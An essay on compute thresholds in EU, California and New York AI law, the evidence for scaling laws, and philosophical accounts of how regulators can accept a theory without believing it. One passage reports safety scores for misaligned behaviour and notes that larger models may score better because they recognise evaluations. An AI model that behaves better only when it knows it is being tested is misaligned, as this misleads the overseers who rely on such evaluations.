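# Using AI compute and capability forecasts to set regulatory thresholds without accepting the theory behind them

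## Compute thresholds and the disputed theory behind them

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which the law places extra duties on an AI model's developer. The European Union, California and New York have each enacted one. Lawmakers like the measure because developers plan their computing in advance and know the amount, at least roughly, before they build a model, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists. The theory behind the measure is that more computation makes models more capable in a regular way, and that more capable models are more dangerous. Very good experiments support part of this theory, but other parts are disputed, and in December 2026 two of its founders supplied evidence against its simpler versions.

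Regulators must decide which AI models to examine closely before the dispute is settled, because new models keep arriving and a public authority has the staff to examine only some of them. This raises the question of whether a regulator may use compute to choose them without first endorsing the theory behind it. Answering it starts with what the laws count, what the theory claims, and how good the evidence is for each part of the theory.

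### What the laws count

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with decimals. A figure such as 10^25 FLOP is therefore a total, whereas FLOPS means operations per second and describes the speed of hardware. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German guide to the European rules, says that people confuse the two surprisingly often, even in official documents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the same mistake.

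Developers estimate the total, C, from either the hardware or the model's design, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out both methods. The hardware formula is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the fraction of that peak they achieved. The design formula is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of training tokens (words or fragments of words). The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter when the network makes a prediction about a token, and four more when training works back through the network to correct it. This formula suits large "dense" language models, in which every parameter helps process every token. For Meta's Llama 3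 405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also the Austrian regulator's estimate.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* (official text as of July 2026). The model is then classed as having systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Providers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can revise the threshold. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine which models are general-purpose, provided they can also generate language, images or video. The Commission set that threshold after estimating the training compute of eight unnamed models with very roughly a billion parameters,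 which ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

California set its compute threshold ten times higher than the European presumption. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general and adaptable model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish summaries of their risk assessments. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a foreseeable, material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or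 to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

New York's RAISE Act ended up close to California's law after a rewrite. An earlier version on the New York State Senate's website combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a computing cost above $100 million, and also covered smaller models distilled from the outputs of such models. The rewritten act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, keeps the 10^26 threshold and drops the cost test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that it also replaces a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

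Both states took their threshold from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, and CSIS traces the high American thresholds to it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but both states still use the figure.

The tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds substantially affects how many models each covers. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, with far fewer above 10^26. There is now a political debate over whether the United States should adopt the lower threshold.

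### Scaling laws, trends and forecasts

People who argue about "the model" behind these thresholds may mean any of three things by it, and they often treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. It relates a model's prediction error to its training compute, number of parameters or amount of training data, and does not include time as a variable.

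An extrapolated trend plots progress against calendar time. The best-known example comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains the method clearly. METR's researchers combined three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems on which an expert can make progress for eight hours. They rated each task by how long it takes a human expert, worked out each model's time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time), and drew a line through six years of models. The line does not use compute, and a regulator could accept the trend without having an opinion about what drives it.

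A forecast of capability or risk is a claim about a specific outcome, such as that models will pass a certain test by a certain date or that a planned model will be able to help build a weapon. Forecasters usually combine several relations, using the result of one as the input to the next. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), for instance, predicts a model's general rating from its release date, then uses that rating to predict how well AI agents will do on tests of software engineering, hacking and AI research. It gives separate forecasts for agents with basic tools and prompts and for agents with carefully optimised ones. Each relation adds its own error, so a forecast can fail even if every scaling law in the literature is correct.

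The scaling law is the oldest of these and the most exact. In its simplest form it is

L(C) = E + (C₀ / C)^α

L is the loss, which measures prediction error. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. C is training compute. E is the error that no amount of compute removes, because language is partly unpredictable. C₀ is a constant that sets the scale, and the exponent α sets how fast the remaining, reducible error shrinks as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible error by the same proportion, so its plot against compute is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

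*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) fitted this relation with E set to zero and found an exponent of about 0.05. At that value, a tenfold increase in compute, which is the gap between the European and Californian thresholds, multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. This is a reduction in prediction error of about 11 percent, and the formula does not relate it to any skill or harm.

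### The theory in five claims

To get from a count of operations to a judgement about danger, somebody has to supply the missing connections. Set out in full, the theory makes five claims:

1. Training compute can be counted.
2. More training compute lowers a model's prediction error in a regular way.
3. Lower prediction error brings particular capabilities at predictable points.
4. Greater capability brings greater risk.
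5. These relations will persist.

The claims differ greatly in standing, and support for one does not carry over to the next.

### Counting compute (claim 1)

The European Commission considers training compute "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate" and asks only that estimates be accurate to within 30 percent. A provider who reports 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used between 6.3 and 11.7 × 10^24, a range that includes the European threshold of 10^25. Still, a 30 percent error is small compared with the tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds.

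Deciding what to include in the total is harder. The Commission counts the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic training data, including samples it discards. It leaves out evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of any larger "parent" model that a smaller one learned from. The California and New York statutes list the original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well), and other material modifications, but they do not mention synthetic data. Two lawyers could count the same model honestly and reach different totals. Because these disagreements are about definition, a regulator can settle them by specifying what counts.

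Outsiders have a much harder time than developers determining how much compute was used to train a model. Most laboratories keep their figures secret for competitive reasons, so public numbers for closed models are estimates. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, arguing that it was a hundred times below the leading models. That would put those models at about 10^27. Four days later, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26, some of them far less, and that outsiders had generally guessed too high. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported his statement in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期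 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

The two figures do not strictly contradict each other. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the Anthropic total includes the later stages of training, but a commenter there pointed out that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to have used more. Claim 1 holds for a developer with access to its own records, but for everyone else only as far as developers disclose theirs.

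### Compute and prediction error (claim 2)

The predictable fall in loss as training compute grows is the best-supported part of the theory. Kaplan and colleagues found power-law trends that held across as many as seven orders of magnitude. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

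Critics of the claim mostly accept the regularity and dispute its exact form, which has changed more than once. Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the effects of size and data:

L(P, D) = E + A / P^a + B / D^b

A and B are constants, and the fitted exponents are about a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Since C ≈ 6PD, a developer with a fixed compute budget can add parameters only by training on fewer tokens. Minimising L under that constraint means increasing P roughly as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55, and the reducible error then falls as C^−0.15. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any new compute into model size. Hoffmann's team tested their own advice by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of its predecessor Gopher, on about four times the data for the same compute. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on nearly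 every evaluation. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from the charts Hoffmann's team had published and could not reproduce one of the team's fits. They obtained different constants and judged the original error bars implausibly narrow.

For a compute threshold, it matters that equal compute means equal error only among models built and trained in the same way. Compute predicts error well when developers divide it between model size and training data in the best proportion, but commercial developers often choose a smaller model because it is cheaper to run. One of the Commission's eight unnamed examples has only 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. In Hoffmann's equation, its reducible error is about 0.49, against 0.30 for a balanced model with the same compute. The example lies far outside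 the range that Hoffmann's team tested, so the exact gap is unreliable, but it is clear enough that the smaller model has the higher error.

Nobody has settled why the scaling laws hold. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), Sharma and Kaplan proposed that text and images vary along a limited number of underlying dimensions, and that a bigger network captures more detail by dividing that space into finer regions. The scaling exponent is then about 4/d, where d is the number of dimensions. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark instead supposed that a network learns discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, starting with the most frequently useful. If usefulness falls off as a power law down the list, so does the average error, even though the network acquires each piece all at once.

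Both accounts yield the same smooth curve, so the curve can't be used to tell which is right. If the geometrical account is right, most abilities should improve gradually. On the other account, a particular skill, including a dangerous one, can appear quite suddenly while the average barely changes.

### Prediction error and capability (claim 3)

Researchers disagree sharply about whether the abilities of large models can be predicted from smaller ones. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They concluded that nobody could have predicted these jumps by extrapolating from the small models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how the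 tasks were scored. If a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and accuracy on each token rises smoothly from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 percent. Giving partial credit for each correct token would show gradual improvement instead.

The reply makes sense as a point about measurement, but it is less reassuring to a regulator than to a scientist. A recipe for a toxin either works or fails, as does an attempt to break into a computer network, so the all-or-nothing score that produces the "mirage" may be the one a regulator cares about.

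Some results support claim 3. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI also correctly predicted the model's pass rate on a set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared around a hundred public models and found that a few underlying factors accounted for most of the differences in their test scores. It also found that several abilities thought to appear suddenly followed a smooth S-shaped curve.

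Successes of this kind may be the exception. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found predictable scaling on only 39 percent of the tasks, and small changes in the experimental set-up could alter the pattern completely. Publication bias probably also makes scaling look more predictable than it is, since clean trends make better figures than scattered points.

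The most damaging evidence is from December 2026. OpenAI had published the perplexity of its base models over time (perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss) and suggested it as a measure of progress, as thezvi noted in *AI #197*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for the industry to adopt pretraining loss as a shared speed limit. In reply, Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the loss of successive models with their scores on a capability index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had losses of about 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, and scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the OpenAI models, 0.876, but scored only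 137, so a limit on loss would have applied to it before the more capable o3.

Kaplan's explanation is reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. He works for a competitor of OpenAI, and Anthropic uses the index internally, but the reversal between GPT-4.5 and o3 is too large for either fact to explain.

These numbers break the link between pretraining loss and capability, but they don't settle whether compute thresholds work, because the laws count total compute, including what goes into reinforcement learning. A threshold could in principle still be justified if claim 3 failed, provided total compute tracked capability in some other way. But the famous straight lines describe pretraining, so they would no longer be the evidence for that relationship.

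In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) also argues against that other route. Models now gain ability after training, when they sample many answers or reason for longer, when developers embed them in software that gives them tools and memory, and when compression fits them onto ordinary hardware. Ansari therefore calls the proposition that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". His conclusion leaves open how well compute predicts capability, even if it doesn't determine it, and he still regards thresholds as a useful first screen.

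### Capability and risk (claim 4)

The EU's AI Act nearly makes claim 4 true by definition. It defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission accepts that a model above the threshold may pose no systemic risk, but treats this as an exception. It also disregards a provider's safeguards when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, so it considers what the model could do without them. California's legislators were more cautious, expressing "concern" that advanced systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, and they named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

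The usual argument for the claim is simple and fairly strong. A model that cannot write working code cannot mount a cyberattack, so for any given misuse there is some level of ability below which the danger is negligible. It does not follow that risk keeps rising with general ability, or that the most capable model is the most dangerous one. Sara Hooker, whose argument Ansari summarises, holds that the relation between training compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute does not always bring more risk.

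Some of Anthropic's own data support Hooker's view. Kaplan noted that in the company's recent safety documents, bigger models do better on an automated score for misaligned behaviour, which falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautioned that bigger models are also more aware of being evaluated, which could produce the same pattern. The scores also cover only the risk from a model's own conduct, not from misuse, and a well-behaved model may still be the more dangerous one in the hands of a criminal.

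McCandlish said that relying only on the 10^26 compute threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, outside the scope of regulation. California's legislature had anticipated this kind of problem, writing in the opening findings of SB 53 that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. Both points are evidence against treating a model's distance from the frontier as a measure of safety, though neither refutes the claim that capability matters.

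### Persistence (claim 5)

Anyone who sets a threshold today and applies it next year assumes that the relations will hold for at least that long. The evidence for this assumption is that the error curves have stayed straight through several enormous increases in scale. The trends over time have been less steady. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's capability index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, with the change occurring in April 2024. METR's time horizons show a similar acceleration, of 40 percent, from October 2024. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and the turn to reinforcement learning. Someone who confidently extrapolated the earlier trend would have underestimated progress, which is the error a safety regulator should fear.

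Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, also changes. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it falls tenfold in a little over two years, so performance that required 10^26 FLOP at the time of the Biden order would have required about 10^25 by early 2026. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, and expects them to improve faster as AI takes over more of the research. The European threshold has drawn complaints for a similar reason. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments were urging the Commission to update the figure, which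 was based on 2023 technology.

The scaling laws are consistent with all of this, because they describe what happens when a developer holds the method fixed and adds compute. A model trained today with 2023 methods would very probably fit the 2023 curve, but no leading laboratory still trains models that way.

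## What a regulator must believe in order to use a model

Suppose a company tells the European Commission that it has trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the AI Act, the official reviewing it must presume that the model has high-impact capabilities until the company shows otherwise, but she doesn't have to believe that it does. People often act on claims they don't believe, especially in law, and philosophers have worked out in some detail what this commits them to. These philosophers disagree about how much evidence such a person needs and what it has to be evidence of. The answer also depends on how the regulator uses the compute figure, since selecting models for closer review requires much less evidence than forbidding someone to train one.

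### Accepting a claim without believing it

L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) distinguishes believing a claim from accepting it. Someone believes a claim if they are disposed to feel that it is true, and accepts it if they have a policy of treating it as given when deciding what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not it feels true. *Reconstructed Empiricism* (Dellsén 2017) gives the example of a defence lawyer who works on the premise that her client is innocent, although she feels strongly that he must be guilty. She can decide to adopt that policy, but she would find it much harder, perhaps impossible, to decide to feel that he is innocent.

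Legislatures sometimes pass laws that treat a claim as true without requiring anyone to believe it. Many American states, for example, presume that a married woman's husband is the father of her child. *Serviceable Truths* (Jasanoff, 2015) explains this rule as a commitment to stable marriages, regardless of the evidence about how married people behave. The European presumption about models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is similar, but its defenders do offer evidence for it.

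Cohen's definitions arguably suit an agency better than a person, because an agency has rules, budgets and published guidelines but no feelings about scaling laws. Its staff may hold any mixture of opinions. Cohen asked whether a jury's verdict should state what the jurors believe or what they accept, and the same question applies to a regulator's finding. If the finding should state what the regulator accepts, the regulator needs good enough reasons for its policy, and it hardly matters whether it "believes in scaling".

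Those reasons can be practical. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another, and that doing so is more than pretence. In his example, someone planning a building project takes the top of every subcontractor's estimate as given, because running out of money would be worse than having some left over. Asked to bet on the final cost, the same person would name a lower figure. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, similarly suggests that when people seem to have moral reasons to believe something against the evidence, what they really have is reasons to accept it. A regulator can therefore plan for the upper end of a capability forecast without thinking it the likeliest outcome. (How far the cost of mistakes should move a threshold is the problem of inductive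 risk.)

Cohen thought that acceptance was all or nothing and extended to whatever follows from the accepted claim. On that view, an agency that accepts 10^25 FLOP as a sign of high capability cannot drop the premise whenever it produces an awkward case. But his definition does not limit what anyone may accept. A defense lawyer's policy of accepting that the client is innocent is reasonable partly because a prosecutor argues the opposite and a court decides between them. An agency choosing a threshold may face no comparable opponent, so it needs its own standard for what it may accept.

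### How much of the theory has to be right

The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen offers one standard. His book *The Scientific Image* (1980) revived the idea that scientists need not believe their theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that, for him, accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is true. A physicist can use atomic theory to design experiments and predict their results while leaving open whether atoms exist. Van Fraassen calls someone who does this a scientific agnostic.

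A regulator who accepts a whole scaling theory in van Fraassen's sense believes that it is empirically adequate, meaning that all its claims about observable events are true, including events that have not happened yet. She can stay agnostic about *why* prediction error falls with compute, and so leave Sharma and Kaplan's geometrical explanation and Michaud's account of discrete skills to the scientists. But most of what critics of compute thresholds dispute is observable, such as whether a model will pass a test or break into a network. She therefore has to believe that capability will go on following compute, which she hoped to leave open.

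His distinction between the observable and the unobservable is also awkward here. He counts only what people can detect with their unaided senses as observable, so the operations inside a chip count as unobservable. Yet the number of operations is about the least controversial part of the theory.

Dellsén offers a more usable version. He points out that a person can adopt a theory as a working premise without even believing that it is empirically adequate. He therefore replaces van Fraassen's definition with the rule that scientists should accept a theory only if the available evidence supports its empirical adequacy, although moral or practical considerations can outweigh this duty. He also allows for partial acceptance. For example, one can rely on Newtonian mechanics for basic calculations but not for working out a star's parallax (the apparent shift in its position as the Earth moves).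 Alexandre goes further in *The Bearer of Scientific Acceptance*, arguing that acceptance should attach to parts of a theory's content rather than to the whole theory. This seems right for compute thresholds, because the evidence for the five claims is so uneven.

In *Essays in Positive Economics* (1953), the economist Milton Friedman argued that a model should be judged by whether it correctly predicts the phenomena it is meant to cover. He defended models whose assumptions nobody thought realistic, such as perfect competition. He argued that the most important theories have assumptions that are "wildly inaccurate descriptive representations of reality", because they leave out whatever doesn't help with prediction, though he did not think that being unrealistic was a merit in itself. Philosophers use the term instrumentalism for the general attitude that theories are instruments for prediction.

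Friedman and van Fraassen would give a regulator different advice about a case like OpenAI's o3, which scored higher than GPT-4.5 on a capability index despite having a higher pretraining loss. Under Friedman's standard, she could ignore the case if she was predicting from total compute and her predictions were still coming true. Under van Fraassen's, she could no longer accept the theory without qualification, because some of its implications about observable test results have turned out false. She could still accept it to a degree, as scientists do with theories they know fail somewhere.

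Friedman's test is hard to apply in practice because it needs a record of predictions and outcomes. Meteorologists have such a record, and *Scientific Models and Decision-Making* (Winsberg and Harvard, 2024) describes how they use it to measure the average error of their forecasts, check whether the errors lean in one direction, and compare the stated probabilities with how often the forecast weather occurred. A regulator can run the same checks on forecasts of benchmark scores, but not on forecasts of catastrophes caused by AI, because there is no series of such catastrophes to compare them with.

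The idea of adequacy for purpose, which the philosopher Wendy Parker has developed in most detail, deals with this better. It means judging a model by whether a particular user, applying it in a particular way and in particular circumstances, is likely to achieve a particular goal, rather than by whether the model is good in general. Winsberg and Harvard compare models to underground maps. Passengers don't mind that the distances are wrong, but if the map showed two separate stations as one, they would try to change trains there.

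They also describe a model of the Earth's temperature that would fail Friedman's test. It treats the planet as a uniform sphere and sets the sunlight it absorbs equal to the heat it radiates, which gives a temperature of about −18 °C. The real average is about 15 °C, so the prediction is poor, but the model explains very well why the Earth settles at a steady temperature instead of continuing to heat up.

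Training compute could be adequate for finding thirty models that deserve a closer look, but useless for ranking them by danger. Convenience also matters, because even a perfectly accurate measure can't help a regulator decide whether to examine a model before its release if the measure is only available six months afterward.

Parker also gives assumptions more weight than Friedman did. If people can't test a model directly for its intended use, they have to look at how it works and how it performed in similar cases. A regulator can therefore ignore the mechanism linking compute to capability if she checks her predictions every month, but not if she is predicting something she can never check.

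### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the theory

A regulator also answers to the people who will live with the results. Jasanoff, who studies how science and law interact, calls the knowledge a regulator needs "serviceable truth". It must be scientifically acceptable and support a reasoned decision. It must also assure people exposed to a risk that their interests have not been sacrificed to "an impossible scientific certainty". She finds the same idea in American administrative law, which requires agencies to have substantial evidence, not certainty.

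This standard allows a regulator to act before researchers settle the argument about scaling, provided the evidence is respectable. But it is stricter than anything in Friedman or van Fraassen in another way, because a threshold must also serve the people it is meant to protect. A threshold that reliably catches large general-purpose models but misses small ones built for biology might be adequate for the purpose written in the statute and still not protect the people whom a biological attack would kill.

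In the 1990s the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people settle on a rule or a result without agreeing on the reasons for it. The US Sentencing Commission reached one in the 1980s. Its members could not reconcile the view that punishment should fit the crime with the view that it should prevent future crimes, so they started from the sentences judges had been giving. Compute thresholds can attract support in the same way. One legislator might vote for a threshold of 10^26 operations because she expects danger to grow with compute, and another because it exempts every start-up in his district.

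Sunstein's approach lets a regulator adopt a threshold without a shared theory, but agreement on a number is not evidence that the threshold works. The agreement may also break down when someone has to revise the number. If better algorithms allow a model trained with 10^25 operations to do what used to take 10^26, a legislator who fears dangerous models will want to lower the threshold. A colleague who wants to protect start-ups will object, and they will have to have the argument they avoided when they set it.

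Sunstein and Parker are in some tension here. Nobody can judge whether a threshold is adequate until somebody states its purpose, but a coalition may hold together only because nobody has stated it. The likely compromise is to agree on a modest purpose, such as "identify models that deserve a safety evaluation". Supporters can endorse that purpose for different reasons, and auditors can still check whether the threshold serves it.

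### What four uses of the theory require

Regulators use compute and forecasts for at least four purposes, which rely on different parts of the theory. The table covers the five claims in order: that compute can be counted, that more compute lowers prediction error, that particular capabilities appear at predictable points as error falls, that capability brings risk, and that these relationships will continue to hold.

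| Use | 1. Counting | 2. Error | 3. Capability | 4. Risk | 5. Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting today's models for scrutiny | Needed | Not needed | Not needed if compute correlates directly with capability | Weak form: serious harm takes some minimum capability | Only until the next check |
| Planning a regulator's workload | Needed, roughly | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Only for the number of large models, over one budget period |
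| Fixing a threshold years ahead | Needed, with a stable definition | Useful as a reason to expect persistence | Needed, or a direct link from total compute to capability | Weak form | Needed, or a drift that the regulator can predict |
| Capping or forbidding training | Needed before training starts, and in a form outsiders can verify | Useful as part of a causal explanation | Needed as cause and effect, at least as a serious possibility | Strong form: models above the cap are too dangerous even with safeguards | Needed for as long as the cap lasts |

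*Sorting* requires little more than a reliable correlation between compute and danger among current models. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, of which 10 are dangerous, and that 20 models lie above the threshold, including 8 of the dangerous ones. A regulator that examines those 20 finds that 40 percent are dangerous, compared with 10 percent if it had picked models at random. It examines 12 harmless models and misses 2 dangerous ones. These results would be the same if compute did nothing to make models dangerous, and the correlation existed only because rich laboratories buy a lot of chips and also hire the best researchers. The regulator does have to examine a few models below the threshold now and then, or it will never find out about the two it missed.

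*Planning a workload* requires believing even less. An agency deciding how many evaluators to hire needs to forecast how many models will cross the threshold next year, which depends mostly on chip supply and companies' budgets. Someone who rejects scaling laws can make this forecast as well as anyone. If it is wrong, the agency will have too many or too few evaluators, which it can correct in the next budget.

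*Fixing a threshold years ahead* is much harder, because the regulator needs a reason to expect the correlation between compute and capability to last. The simplest form of that assumption, that a given level of performance will keep requiring the same amount of compute, is already false. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute required halves about every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of about 23 in three years. A regulator who knew the rate could build this drift into the law, but small differences in the rate have large effects. Over three years, a halving time of twelve months would give a factor of 8, and one of six months would give 64.

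*Capping or forbidding training* depends most on the theory. Winsberg and Harvard distinguish prediction, which concerns what will happen, from projection, which concerns what would happen under different interventions. A regulator considering a cap needs a projection of how capable models would become if nobody could train above the limit. A correlation is not enough to make that projection. If good researchers and better algorithms account for most of the danger, and large computing budgets merely accompany them, a cap on compute would leave most of the danger in place.

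A cap also keeps regulators from getting evidence that could show the cap is wrong. A regulator that examines a model and finds it harmless learns that the threshold may be too low, but nobody can examine a model that was never trained because the law banned it.

Doubts about claim 3 can count in favour of a cap as well as against it. If dangerous abilities appear suddenly at points that nobody can foresee, a government has some reason to stop before it reaches them. But it can't justify a particular number by saying that the danger starts there. A supporter of the cap would then have to base the case on how bad the possible harm is, and make weaker claims for the forecast.

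### Acting on a theory while denying it

Several philosophers, including Simon Blackburn and Paul Horwich, have argued that accepting a theory is the same as believing it. On this view, to believe a theory is to be disposed to behave in certain ways, and someone who relies on it for all her predictions and explanations already behaves in those ways. Paul Teller argued instead that what van Fraassen calls belief is really only acceptance. Van Fraassen, replying to Teller and Arthur Fine in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, counts the distinction among the key ideas he needs to state his view. If Blackburn and Horwich are right, a regulator that selects models by compute believes the theory, even if it publicly denies this.

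Dellsén compares two biologists who both use the theory of natural selection at work. One believes none of it, for religious reasons, while the other believes it is right about everything observable. They may do identical work, but outside the laboratory only the second will tend to say that the theory makes correct predictions. Likewise, an official can sort models by compute and still advise a colleague in another ministry not to base an industrial strategy on scaling laws.

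There is a simpler reply, which I think most regulators would find more convincing—that they never use the whole theory.

A false theory can have true consequences, which is why engineers still use Newtonian mechanics. A regulator that sorts models by compute relies on one consequence of the theory behind the forecasts, that models trained with more compute are more often worth examining. It can accept this and reject nearly everything else in the theory. It would contradict itself only if it used compute to look for harmful models while believing that compute had no bearing on which models could do harm.

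### Predicting beyond the observed range

It is harder to answer the complaint that a pattern alone gives no reason to expect anything outside the range where people have observed it. In *Economic Methodology*, Milton Friedman's son David discusses a critic who took his father's approach to be blind curve fitting, and the trouble with blind curve fitting is that infinitely many curves fit any set of data. Suppose a capability score was 10, 20 and 30 in three successive years. With t as the number of years since the first score, all three results fit the formula

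score = 10 + 10t + k × t(t − 1)(t − 2)

for any value of k, because the last term is zero in each of those years. In the fourth year, when t = 3, the formula gives 40 + 6k. That is 40 if k is 0, but 70 if k is 5 and 10 if k is −5. The three scores cannot tell anyone which is right.

Gideon Rosen raised a similar problem for van Fraassen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out that the evidence to date does not favour the hypothesis that a theory fits all observable events over the hypothesis that it fits everything observed so far. Van Fraassen explained the past success of theories by comparing them to competing species, where only those that capture real regularities survive. That may explain why the surviving theories fit past data, but it gives little reason to expect them to fit data from new conditions.

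The objection has little force when the regulator is sorting models, because the new ones mostly resemble those already examined and the regulator can soon check, but it largely succeeds against a threshold fixed years ahead. The regulator needs some reason to expect the pattern to continue, though that reason can fall well short of a complete theory. For example, both leading explanations of scaling laws imply that prediction error will keep falling smoothly, so a regulator can expect that much without choosing between them. But this supports only claim 2, and a threshold depends on capability, not prediction error.

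Knowing why a pattern holds also helps people anticipate when it will break. Anyone who understood that pretraining loss measures only how well a model predicts text had a reason to distrust it as a guide to capability once developers turned to reinforcement learning. Someone who knew only the curve would have discovered the problem afterwards. A regulator without a good explanation can compensate by shortening the forecast, committing to a number for one year instead of five.

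### Theory in the choice of variables

A critic might also say that people can never avoid theory, because they use it to decide what to measure. Regulators count arithmetic operations because they already think computation is related to capability. Winsberg and Harvard use the term "representational decisions" for choices about what to include in a model and how to represent it, and they stress that these choices depend on the model's purpose. The Commission made such a decision when it counted the compute used to generate synthetic training data but not the compute used in failed experiments.

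All this is true, but a regulator can have reasons to keep using a variable other than the theory that suggested it. It can compare training compute with spending, staff numbers or benchmark scores, and see which best identifies the models that turn out to need attention. If office space worked best, a regulator could use it with no theory at all, at least until developers moved to smaller offices to avoid the threshold.

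The objection is stronger when it concerns the outcome the regulator wants to predict. The regulator has to decide what "needing attention" means before it compares any variables, and an agency worried about cyberattacks will test for different abilities from one worried about loss of control. A regulator can't make that choice from data alone, because it depends on a view of which harms matter and how they might come about. Even a regulator that takes no position on scaling therefore needs some theory of harm.

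### Rejecting the theory and suspending judgement

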